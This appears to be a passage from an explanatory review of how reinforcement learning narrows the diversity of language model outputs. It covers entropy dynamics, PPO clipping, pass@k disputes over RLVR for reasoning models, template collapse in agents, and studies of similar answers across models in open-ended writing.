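Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps roughly halves the variance of the drift, as does doubling the number of independent samples per step. Neither change affects the average gradient, so the 24:1 ratio in the worked example stays the same. Comparing runs with different group sizes and random seeds could therefore help separate drift from the effect of the average gradient. Both could have contributed to the collapse in GX-Chen and colleagues' test with the numbers 1 and 2.

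### Entropy and covariance

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, describe the narrowing token by token. For a small change Δz in the logits at one position in the text, the change in entropy is approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz)

The covariance is an average over possible tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. When tokens that are already likely receive larger logit increases, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. The formula follows from the derivative of entropy with respect to a logit, which is −p_i(log p_i + H). Multiplying each token's derivative by its logit change Δz_i and summing gives the negative of the covariance.

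Cui and colleagues link the formula to reward through the fact that a policy-gradient update changes a logit in proportion to the advantage. As a result, rewarding a likely token lowers entropy and rewarding a rare one raises it, according to *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training software verl. In Cui and colleagues' runs, the covariance stayed mostly positive, which explains the steady fall in entropy, and its values matched the measured changes exactly.

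Two later studies tested how well the covariance between log probability and advantage predicts changes in entropy, and their results seem to conflict. Jin and colleagues recorded the covariance throughout several training runs, using one version for the plain policy gradient and another for the natural policy gradient. Both versions had only weak rank correlations with the actual changes in entropy. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, found that the covariance predicted the direction of the change in 42 of 44 intervals between saved checkpoints and explained about 94% of the variation in its size.

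Yu and colleagues put the actual changes in the logits into the formula, whereas Jin and colleagues used advantages instead. The formula is a first-order approximation that holds for any small update, whatever caused it, so the close fit Yu and colleagues found mainly shows that the changes between checkpoints were small enough for the approximation to work. Replacing logit changes with advantages is accurate only if training follows the simple gradient rule. Jin and colleagues suggest that their correlations were weak because their runs used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to its past gradients. Shared parameters and sampling noise could also weaken the correlations.

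The covariance formula therefore reliably describes how entropy changes, but the evidence that advantages alone predict those changes in ordinary training is much weaker. Yu and colleagues used only one random seed and one family of models, and they left out a run that failed during training.

Even an exact prediction of entropy would not reveal which kind of variety is disappearing. Yu and colleagues show that the entropy of complete answers splits into three parts when a program marks each answer correct or incorrect:

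total entropy = uncertainty about success + p₊ × entropy among correct answers + p₋ × entropy among wrong answers

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer. In the first step of the worked example, total entropy, calculated with natural logarithms, rises from 0.90 to 0.96. The covariance is negative because the most likely answer is the wrong one. But entropy among correct answers falls from 0.56 to 0.54, so the narrowing has already begun even though total entropy, the usual measure, is rising.

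Conversely, total entropy can fall because the model makes fewer kinds of mistake. In all 12 trained models that Yu and colleagues examined, average token entropy was higher in failed answers than in successful ones. Failed answers might come from harder questions, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only questions that each model answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. The difference remained in all 12 models but was statistically clear in only ten.

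### Whether better performance uses up entropy

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve relating performance R to entropy H:

R = b − c × exp(H)

The constants b and c come from the training data. On this account, a model gains performance by losing entropy, and its performance can reach at most b − c, when entropy is zero.

Jin and colleagues found that a model can gain accuracy without giving up entropy. When their adjustable bonus held entropy near its starting level, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition kept rising and passed the accuracy of the model trained without the bonus. Across several training methods, lower entropy was associated with higher average accuracy on one programming benchmark but lower accuracy on a test of following instructions. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, one method drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the two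 models trained this way still correctly answered 61% and 71% of MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems. The curve is therefore not a general limit, though it may describe runs that do nothing to control entropy.

### Positive and negative updates

Jin and colleagues argue that tokens with positive advantages cause most of the fall in entropy. A positive update raises the sampled token's probability and lowers the probabilities of the others. Likely tokens are sampled most often, so these updates concentrate probability on them. A negative update usually takes probability from a likely token and spreads it over the alternatives.

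In one experiment, a model trained without negative advantages had an entropy of 0.015, while one trained without positive advantages had an entropy of 0.88. The second model averaged 42.7% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.0% for a model trained with ordinary GRPO.

Negative updates can raise entropy and still worsen the balance between correct answers. When the model in the worked example samples the wrong answer, the update lowers that answer's logit and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the common correct answer gains more than the rare one. Negative updates account for 40% of the initial widening of the gap between the two.

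The same study also casts doubt on Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues that blocks updates for a small share of the tokens with high covariance. Jin and colleagues compared it with blocking an equal share of positive-advantage tokens at random, which reached almost the same average accuracy (44.9% against 45.0%). But Clip-Cov kept more entropy (0.21 against 0.06) and had a higher pass@64 on the mathematics benchmarks (75.8% against 73.1%), so choosing tokens by covariance may help coverage more than accuracy.

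### Clipping and rare tokens

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method from which GRPO takes its update rule, limits how far a model can move after generating a batch of answers. The software usually splits the batch into parts and updates the model after each one, so every part after the first comes from a slightly outdated version of the model. PPO therefore tracks a ratio ρ for each token, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the batch. A token's gradient becomes zero once ρ rises above 1 + ε if its advantage is positive, or falls below 1 − ε if its advantage is negative, where ε is usually 0.2.

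This limit is relative, so it restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. In an example from *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, a token with probability 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012. For a token with probability 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping never limits its increase. The DAPO team observed that tokens hitting the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

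Their change, called clip-higher, raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. In a single batch, the rare token's probability can now rise from 0.01 to 0.0128 instead of 0.012. If it rose to the limit in every batch, it would reach 0.5 in about 16 batches instead of 22. The team kept the lower limit because lowering it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero.

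*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) proves that clipping alone shifts entropy in a simple case where rewards are random and give the model nothing to learn. The lower limit raises entropy because it stops some negative updates, and the upper limit reduces entropy because it stops some positive updates to rare tokens.

Jin and colleagues compared several settings with four updates per batch. The table gives their results on the five mathematics benchmarks.

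| Clipping range for ρ | Entropy | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 (standard) | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| 0.8 to 1.28 (clip-higher) | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| 0.72 to 1.2 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| 0.88 to 1.2 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

Clip-higher increased entropy about thirtyfold, but pass@64 rose by only 2.5 percentage points and average accuracy fell by one point. On programming and instruction-following tests, pass@64 and average accuracy were both lower than with standard clipping. Gains in other experiments were also modest. In the DAPO system, adding clip-higher raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%. According to verl, it raised the average over seven mathematics benchmarks by 0.2 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 1.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter model.

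Clipping cannot be the original cause of the narrowing, because entropy still fell when Jin and colleagues trained without it. Entropy also fell when they made just one update per batch, where ρ is 1 and neither clipping limit applies. Additional updates on the same batch amplified the change in entropy, which fell faster with standard clipping and rose faster with clip-higher.

### The proposal to limit repeated reinforcement

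*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, an online forum post, argues that collapse occurs because one kind of reward can reinforce the same behaviour without limit. In its example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. Training subtracts V, an estimate of the usual reward, from each reward and adds the result to the logit of the chosen word. V starts at 0 and always moves to the latest reward.

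The first "wedding" has an advantage of 1, and its probability rises from 50% to 73%. V is now 1, so a later "party" has an advantage of −0.5 and loses probability. This brings V down to 0.5, and the next "wedding" again appears better than expected. As this cycle repeats, the logit for "wedding" grows forever.

The post proposes action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), which replaces V with a separate prediction for each action. Once the model has learned that "wedding" earns 1, another reward of 1 matches the prediction and causes no update. Each word's logit therefore rises by its reward and then stops, which leaves "wedding" at about 62%. In this simple setting, the final policy is the same as the optimum with a KL penalty at β = 1.

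Experiments with ACTDE gave mixed results. A very small network played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. With PPO, the network quickly learned the best strategy, alternating between cooperating and defecting. The network trained with ACTDE did not collapse to one strategy, but its behaviour varied across ten trials and drifted slowly, possibly towards choosing at random. A planned comparison on text adventure games produced no result because the language models did not learn to play.

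One commenter disputed the diagnosis, arguing that the oscillation in V comes from a learning rate that never decreases, and that the real problem is updating greedily on the actions tried so far. The three-answer example supports part of this objection, because its baseline J is always exact and the policy still narrows. It also supports the post's broader point, because the common answer's logit grows without limit as long as any errors remain. Another commenter pointed out that complete collapse is desirable when one option is harmful. The post's main author later wrote that new evidence had made him think RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse in language models, but he stood by the theoretical analysis under its assumptions.

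### Gradient starvation in supervised learning

A similar effect occurs in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. In gradient starvation, the model quickly learns one feature that removes most of the error, which shrinks the gradient for other useful features.

Suppose a model must tell two kinds of animal apart, and in the training photographs both the background and the animal's shape identify the label perfectly. Give the label y the value +1 or −1. Let the background feature equal 3y and the shape feature equal y, so the background produces a signal three times as strong. The model adds the two features, multiplied by weights w₁ and w₂, and uses the total to calculate the probability of each label. Its score in favour of the correct label is

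m = 3w₁ + w₂

Under the usual training loss, gradient flow changes the background weight w₁ at the rate 3q and the shape weight w₂ at the rate q, where q = 1/(1 + exp(m)) is the probability the model gives to the wrong label. Because both rates depend on q, learning the background feature slows learning about shape as it pushes q towards zero, even though the model has barely used shape.

If both weights start at zero, w₁ is always three times w₂, so the background supplies 90% of the score. When the model is 99% confident in the correct label, m is 4.6, and shape contributes 0.46 of that. If a new photograph has no background signal, the model's confidence in the correct label drops to 61%. If the background points to the wrong animal, it drops to 2.5%. A model trained to the same confidence on shape alone would be 99% confident in the correct label in both cases.

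Gradient starvation is one possible source of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient methods to rely on simple features when more complex ones would also work. In the example, the model does not learn about shape because it makes too few errors. Training it on photographs whose background and shape are associated with different labels would produce new errors that it could correct only by using shape. A penalty that spreads probability over more labels would make the model less confident without training it to rely on shape over background.

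## Reasoning models: better first answers, fewer distinct solutions

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. Developers train them largely with RLVR on mathematics and programming problems, which makes them much more likely to be right on the first attempt. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether this training also shrinks the set of problems the models can solve given many attempts.

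### Base models catch up when k is large

The dispute began in April 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RLVR on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, on six benchmarks ranging from school word problems to AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The researchers drew 128 answers per problem on the easier benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the harder ones.

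The trained models were more accurate on a first attempt, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the largest base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Two models with especially strong AIME results started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images showed the same pattern.

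The loss grows with the length of training. In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues used GRPO without a KL penalty to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. They tested the model on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
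| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On Omni-MATH, the first 150 training steps brought most of the gain in first-attempt accuracy and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. On MATH500, the trained model was ahead of its base model even at k = 256 at step 150, but not at step 300. Models trained with five other algorithms all beat the base model's pass@256 on MATH500, and three of them beat it on Omni-MATH, though by less than one point. The base model's advantage at large k is therefore common in these experiments but not universal.

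### Whether training only reweights existing solutions

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to follow correct reasoning that its base model could already produce, but adds no new kinds of reasoning. Their most direct evidence is a comparison of the problems solved before and after training. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model 20, including one the starting model had missed.

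They also measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. The base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same perplexity as the most predictable of the base model's own answers. This fits the idea of reweighting, but the test covered only two AIME problems. In contrast, distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's worked solutions, raised the whole pass@k curve well above the base model's.

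In the GRPO experiment, pass@256 on the training problems themselves fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. Perfectly optimising a right-or-wrong reward would never reduce it, so the loss must come from the training process, and reweighting alone does not explain why a model stops solving problems.

Low entropy only partly explains the trained model's lower pass@k. Yue and colleagues raised its temperature, a sampling setting that spreads probability over more tokens, until its entropy matched the base model's. This improved its pass@k slightly, but not to the base model's level. Adding a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) left first-attempt accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Sampling 32 answers per training problem instead of eight raised pass@128, but that run was shorter because it needed more computation, and shorter training by itself tends to preserve coverage.

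### Updates on problems the model already solves

A reply from June 2026 accepts that coverage falls but disputes what the fall means. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that most RLVR updates go to problems where they cannot raise pass@k at large k. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

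k(1 − p)^(k−1)

For k = 256, this rate is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 1/8. Training commonly samples eight answers per problem. If one is correct, the estimated p is 1/8, and at that value pass@256 is within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Further updates can make the model answer correctly more often, but they can barely increase coverage.

However, the estimate of 1/8 can be far too high. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time gets at least one success in eight attempts about 4% of the time, and its true pass@256 is 0.72. Chen and colleagues allow for this with a Bayesian calculation that averages over possible values of p. If each result from zero to eight successes is given equal weight, problems with no success still account for 97% of the possible benefit.

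To test the argument, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data). After epoch 5, the success rate on training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on new MATH500 problems stayed near 72%. On two harder benchmarks, average first-attempt accuracy rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping at epoch 5 would have avoided only part of the fall in pass@256, because the base model averaged 79.7%.

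The researchers then followed individual problems from three benchmarks. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model had solved 711 and failed on the other 265. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of those 265. By epoch 20, it solved only 38 of them and could no longer solve 152 of the 711. A change in pass@256 combines gains and losses, so the score can fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems.

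Random sampling can make a problem appear newly solved even if the model has not changed. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts will fail all 256 attempts about 8% of the time. But if training had changed nothing, gains and losses would be about equally common, so 152 losses against 38 gains indicate a real decline.

Evidence for real gains is weaker. By epoch 20, Chen and colleagues counted 32 strong losses, where a problem went from at least five correct answers to none, but only three strong gains, where the reverse happened. Chance could explain the three gains, since it would produce about nine changes in each direction on average if every problem had the success probability that makes such changes most likely.

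They offer a further experiment as evidence that training can expand coverage. Each version of the model learned only from problems with a particular number of successes in eight attempts. Learning only from problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two benchmarks, while problems with more successes tended to produce larger declines.

This result fits the overtraining account, but the versions also differed in the direction of their updates. Correct answers received a reward of +1 and wrong answers −1, so training only on unsolved problems produced only negative updates, and training only on fully solved problems produced only positive ones. Jin and colleagues had found that positive updates cause most of the fall in entropy, so the direction of the updates could explain some of the difference that Chen and colleagues attribute to the choice of problems. Chen and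 colleagues' results also come from one model family and one training run per method.

### Adding solutions from a teacher

In ordinary GRPO, the rewards produce no update when the answers in a group are all wrong or all correct. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a success. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) address this by showing the model a few worked solutions to problems near the limit of its ability.

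The method runs in three rounds. Each round begins by sampling up to 256 answers per training problem from the student model to find which problems it solves easily, rarely or never. A teacher model then writes structured solutions to 20 to 43 of the problems the student rarely or never solves, and the student learns to imitate them. Finally, the student trains with GRPO on a set of problems that includes hard ones but also enough that it can sometimes solve.

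The researchers applied the method to five models and compared it with ordinary RLVR on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. The table gives the average change in pass@256 from each base model, in percentage points.

| Model | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −5.0 | +10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +14.1 | +17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −15.0 | +7.0 |
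| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | +2.0 | +5.8 |

Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average with the curriculum and fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR. Average first-attempt accuracy also rose for every model under the curriculum. There were 538 cases in which a base model failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts, and the curriculum-trained model solved the problem in 226 of them.

These results are consistent with those of Yue and colleagues, who had already found that solutions from a stronger teacher can extend a model's range. Cai and colleagues did not report results for a model trained only on the teacher's solutions, so their experiment cannot separate the teacher's contribution from that of reinforcement learning. It supports the narrower claim that a small amount of outside guidance combined with RLVR can raise both pass@1 and pass@256.

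The ordinary RLVR results are more relevant to the original dispute because they involve no teacher. The average change of −0.5 points combines a large gain for Qwen3-8B with a large loss for the Llama model, so coverage at k = 256 does not fall for every model. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

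The paper reports two different pass@1 scores for the curriculum-trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500. The main results give 63.9%, but the full list of pass@k values gives 46.1% and shows 63.9% as the pass@2 value. Both are far above the base model's 17.7%. Small differences in AIME scores should also be treated with caution, because each AIME benchmark has only 30 problems and one extra solved problem changes a score by 3.3 points.

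### Lucky guesses and answer formats

Lucky guesses matter even on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed uniformly at random would have a pass@1024 of 64%. If guessing explained the base models' lead at large k, the lead would be little evidence about their reasoning.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the models were guessing by reading the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the school-level benchmark, each model solved 25 such problems. The base model produced at least one valid argument for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. For AIME 2024, the researchers first removed 12 problems whose answers the base model could guess without working. The base model still overtook the trained one on the remaining 18. Among the hardest of these, the base model had valid working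 for five of its six clear cases, and the trained model for four of six. The same crossover appeared in programming, where guessing is even less likely because a solution must pass every unit test.

Answer format can cause the opposite error, because the checker may reject a base model's correct answer for the way it is presented. When Chen and colleagues accepted a response if any of its marked answers was correct, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning after RLVR is therefore probably better answer formatting, especially early in training.

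The choice of k also affects which model scores higher. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a method that gives less weight to positive updates matched the base model's pass@256 on AIME 2025 but scored 3.9 points below it on OlympiadBench. Harder problems have lower success probabilities, so a loss of coverage may become visible only with more samples. A test that stops at k = 256 can miss a decline that would appear at k = 1,024.

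### Counting different correct solutions

Pass@k treats all correct answers alike, so d'Aliberti and colleagues used ModeBench, whose checker identifies each solution, to measure how RLVR changes the variety of correct answers. Besides graph colouring and the arithmetic game, ModeBench has meal-planning, algebra and Python tasks. Meal-planning solutions differ if the final plans differ. Algebra solutions differ if the model reaches the same result by different steps. For Python tasks, the checker compares the values that the programs return, so differently written programs with the same output count as one solution.

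The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B using three RLVR methods on each kind of task, with five random seeds. Training reduced the chance that two correct answers differ in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and method. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with one GRPO variant, it did so for as few as 22. The same general pattern appeared in a smaller Qwen2.5 model and in a one-billion-parameter model from another family, Falcon3.

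Measured this way, narrowing is more consistent across experiments than the decline in pass@256, and it depends less on the number of samples. When the researchers quadrupled the answers per problem to 32, the chance that two correct answers differed changed by at most one percentage point in the trained models. Guessing and presentation also affect it less, because the checker verifies each solution and ignores superficial differences in wording. However, the result depends on how a solution is defined, and it comes from models with at most three billion parameters on artificial tasks.

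Leading commercial and open models also repeat solutions on these tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July 2026, solved each of 128 graph-colouring problems on all eight attempts, but those eight attempts contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. Even with 512 attempts at each Python problem, the model found only one to four different solutions on average, out of several hundred possible.

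d'Aliberti and colleagues could only sample from the leading models, whose earlier versions and training data were unavailable to them. Their low variety may come from RLVR, from other stages of training or from the models' design. The experiments on small models provide the evidence that RLVR causes narrowing. Mixing answers from two independently developed models covered more solutions than sampling from either one alone, because the models had settled on different favourites.

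### Reasoning that varies but ignores the input

Agents are models that act over several turns, for example by browsing a website or running code, and receive new information after each action. They can lose useful variety in a way that ordinary entropy measurements miss. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes template collapse, in which an agent's reasoning varies from sample to sample but depends little on the input.

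They separate the two kinds of variety with a standard identity from information theory. Let X be the input and Z the reasoning text. Then

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z) is the entropy of the reasoning over all inputs. H(Z|X), the within-input entropy, measures how much the reasoning varies when the input stays the same. I(X;Z), the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input.

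Suppose an agent faces two inputs equally often and has four possible lines of reasoning, A, B, C and D. If it chooses equally between A and B for the first input and between C and D for the second, the within-input entropy and the mutual information between input and reasoning are both 1 bit. If it instead chooses equally among all four for either input, the within-input entropy rises to 2 bits and the mutual information falls to zero. Total entropy is 2 bits in both cases. A developer who tracked only within-input entropy would see greater variety and might miss that the agent's reasoning no longer depended on the input.

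Exact mutual information is impractical to calculate for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from the model's own probabilities. For each piece of reasoning in a training batch, they calculate how probable it would be after each input in the batch. If the reasoning depends on its input, it should be most probable after the input that produced it. With 64 inputs, reasoning that ignores them would be matched to the right one by chance 1.6% of the time.

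Across the experiments, one version of this mutual information estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final task performance, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy measures. Mutual information was thus the better indicator, although it left much of the variation in performance unexplained.

Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to weak reward signals. When an agent's attempts at a task all earn similar rewards, reward contributes little to the update, but KL penalties and entropy bonuses still contribute. The researchers sorted inputs into six groups by how much their rewards varied. The reward part of the gradient grew with this variation, while the part from the KL and entropy terms stayed about the same size.

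This explanation is more convincing for the entropy bonus than for the KL penalty, because an entropy bonus favours varied text whatever the input. A KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model, whose reasoning may depend on the input. The size of the gradient does not show whether it makes reasoning more or less dependent on the input.

Their remedy updates the model only on the inputs whose rewards vary most. They report that it improved both input dependence and task performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code execution. It discards the problems on which every attempt fails, which Chen and colleagues consider the most valuable for coverage. But the two recommendations apply to different training set-ups. Chen and colleagues used no KL penalty and gave wrong answers a reward of −1, so a group of failures could still produce a useful update. Under GRPO with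 KL and entropy terms, the rewards from such a group produce no update, so only the KL and entropy terms change the model.

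## Open-ended writing: similar answers within and between models

Because no program can check whether a poem, a slogan or a piece of career advice is correct, developers usually use RLHF to train models for these requests. Loss of variety is also harder to measure in open-ended writing than on puzzles with countable solutions. Most researchers compare embeddings of the answers, and much of the disagreement is about how much similarity to expect among good answers.

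### Variety before and after reward training

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of RLHF with supervised fine-tuning and best-of-n sampling. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes several answers and the software returns the one with the highest reward. RLHF did better than supervised fine-tuning on inputs unlike the training examples, but it produced less diverse outputs.

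The loss of diversity depended on the task. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that Kirk and colleagues found it in summarisation, both among summaries of one text and between summaries of different texts, but found no meaningful difference in diversity when models followed general instructions. How diversity is measured also matters. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* followed a series of models through a controlled training pipeline and found that supervised and reward-based steps affect the variety of next-token predictions differently from the variety of finished outputs.

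### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of finished models, *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4, a dataset they call Infinity-Chat, and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, reporting 25 models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, and the researchers averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of one model's answers to the same request. This average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

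The sampling settings removed some variety from the answers before the researchers compared them. The temperature was 1.0, but top-p was 0.9, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step, up to 10% of the total probability. When they repeated the test at a temperature of 2.0 with min-p sampling, which scales the cut-off with the probability of the most likely token, 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

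Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used some of the same phrases to describe a set of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. In the paper's best-known example, the 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. The embeddings, plotted in two dimensions, formed one large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

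The researchers also tested whether automatic scorers agree with people about such answers. For each of 50 requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of answers. The researchers correlated the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four language models acting as judges. The correlations were weaker among answers of similar quality, and also among answers that divided the raters.

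Part of this fall is a statistical effect. Suppose a reward model's score equals an answer's quality plus a random error, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71. Among answers whose quality has a standard deviation of only 0.3, it drops to 0.29, even though the errors are no larger. Disagreement among raters also makes an average of 25 ratings less precise. The result therefore does not show that reward models make larger errors on these answers. But the errors matter more for training on these answers, because they largely decide which of two equally good answers scores higher. A weak KL penalty then turns a small gap in reward into a large gap in probability.

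### The reassessment

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues disputed the main findings on repetition in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). They asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and 11 other topics, and reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models.

The new analysis did not support the two groups in the time example. A two-dimensional plot captured only 25–41% of the variation in the new embeddings, and every clustering method found more than two clusters on every topic. The researchers then had a language model record what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 new answers, some of which offered several metaphors. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In the answers from the original models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The answers therefore had no distinct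 second group, but concentrated on rivers more than the original description suggested. Time was also an unusually favourable example for showing similarity, because each model's own answers varied less on it than on any of the other 11 topics.

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. A description of an imaginary religion and an essay about oxygen share no topic, vocabulary or format, so any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike. For a stricter comparison, they used pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. They identified these pairs in two ways, by having a language model label the ideas and by clustering the embeddings. The table compares these pairs with all the pairs in Jiang and colleagues' min-p test.

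| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, by language-model labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different clusters of embeddings | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs in the original study | 81% | 61% |

A similarity of 0.7 is thus normal even for answers with different ideas. A difference remains at 0.8, which the original pairs exceed 1.9 to 3.1 times as often as the pairs with different ideas. But this does not show that models are narrower than people, because some of the original pairs share an idea, as would some pairs of answers from any group of human writers. People have also long used the river as a metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of these answers.

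The two teams also disagreed about remedies. Jiang and colleagues concluded from the min-p test that solutions must come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that min-p has never been shown to increase diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods that leave the model unchanged. They tested five rewordings of the metaphor request. The strongest told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. It raised the effective rank of each model's answers, a measure of how many directions their embeddings spread in, from 17.4 to 28.9.

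It is less clear whether the rewordings produced more ideas. With the strongest rewording, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the share of answers that the model could not classify roughly doubled. The researchers did not measure whether quality changed.

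In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues word several of these claims more cautiously. They describe two visually prominent regions in the plot, present the unrelated pairs only as a reference for the scale, and treat both sampling methods and training as part of the solution.

### A human comparison in 13 languages

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with human ones, which neither earlier study had done. They chose 390 requests in 13 languages, most with at least three human answers, from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Then they sampled 50 answers to each request from 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

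The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. Comparing one model with several people is biased towards a large gap, because nobody can sample the same person 50 times. Comparing different models with different people is fairer, and still leaves a gap of 0.093. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, where the human answers were more alike.

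The gap for repeated answers from one model appeared in all 13 languages with three different embedding networks, and also with a measure that only counts shared four-character sequences. The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human ones 585, so the researchers repeated the comparison with every answer cut to 500 characters, which barely changed the gap.

They did not run these checks on the comparison between models, so length or a common chatbot style could account for some of the 0.093. They also measured how similar the texts were rather than counting ideas, so their results do not answer Schaeffer and colleagues' question of whether models repeat ideas more than people do.

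Some of the differences between languages reflect the models' ability rather than their creativity. The smallest models wrote incoherent text in Basque and Japanese, and incoherent answers have low similarity. Models that translated better into a language also had a larger diversity gap in it. This association remained when Davey and colleagues excluded cases where the model often answered in the wrong language. They speculate that two model families, OLMo 2 and Mistral, kept more variety because their developers steered them less heavily after pretraining. Davey and colleagues did not vary the training of any model, so they cannot establish the cause of either pattern.

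### Why different models might agree

Similarity between models narrows down the possible causes. Random drift during training should make separate models settle on different answers, as seems to have happened on d'Aliberti and colleagues' puzzles. If models from several companies all produce the same metaphor most often, their training probably has something in common, which may be overlapping web text, text written by other language models, or human raters with similar tastes.

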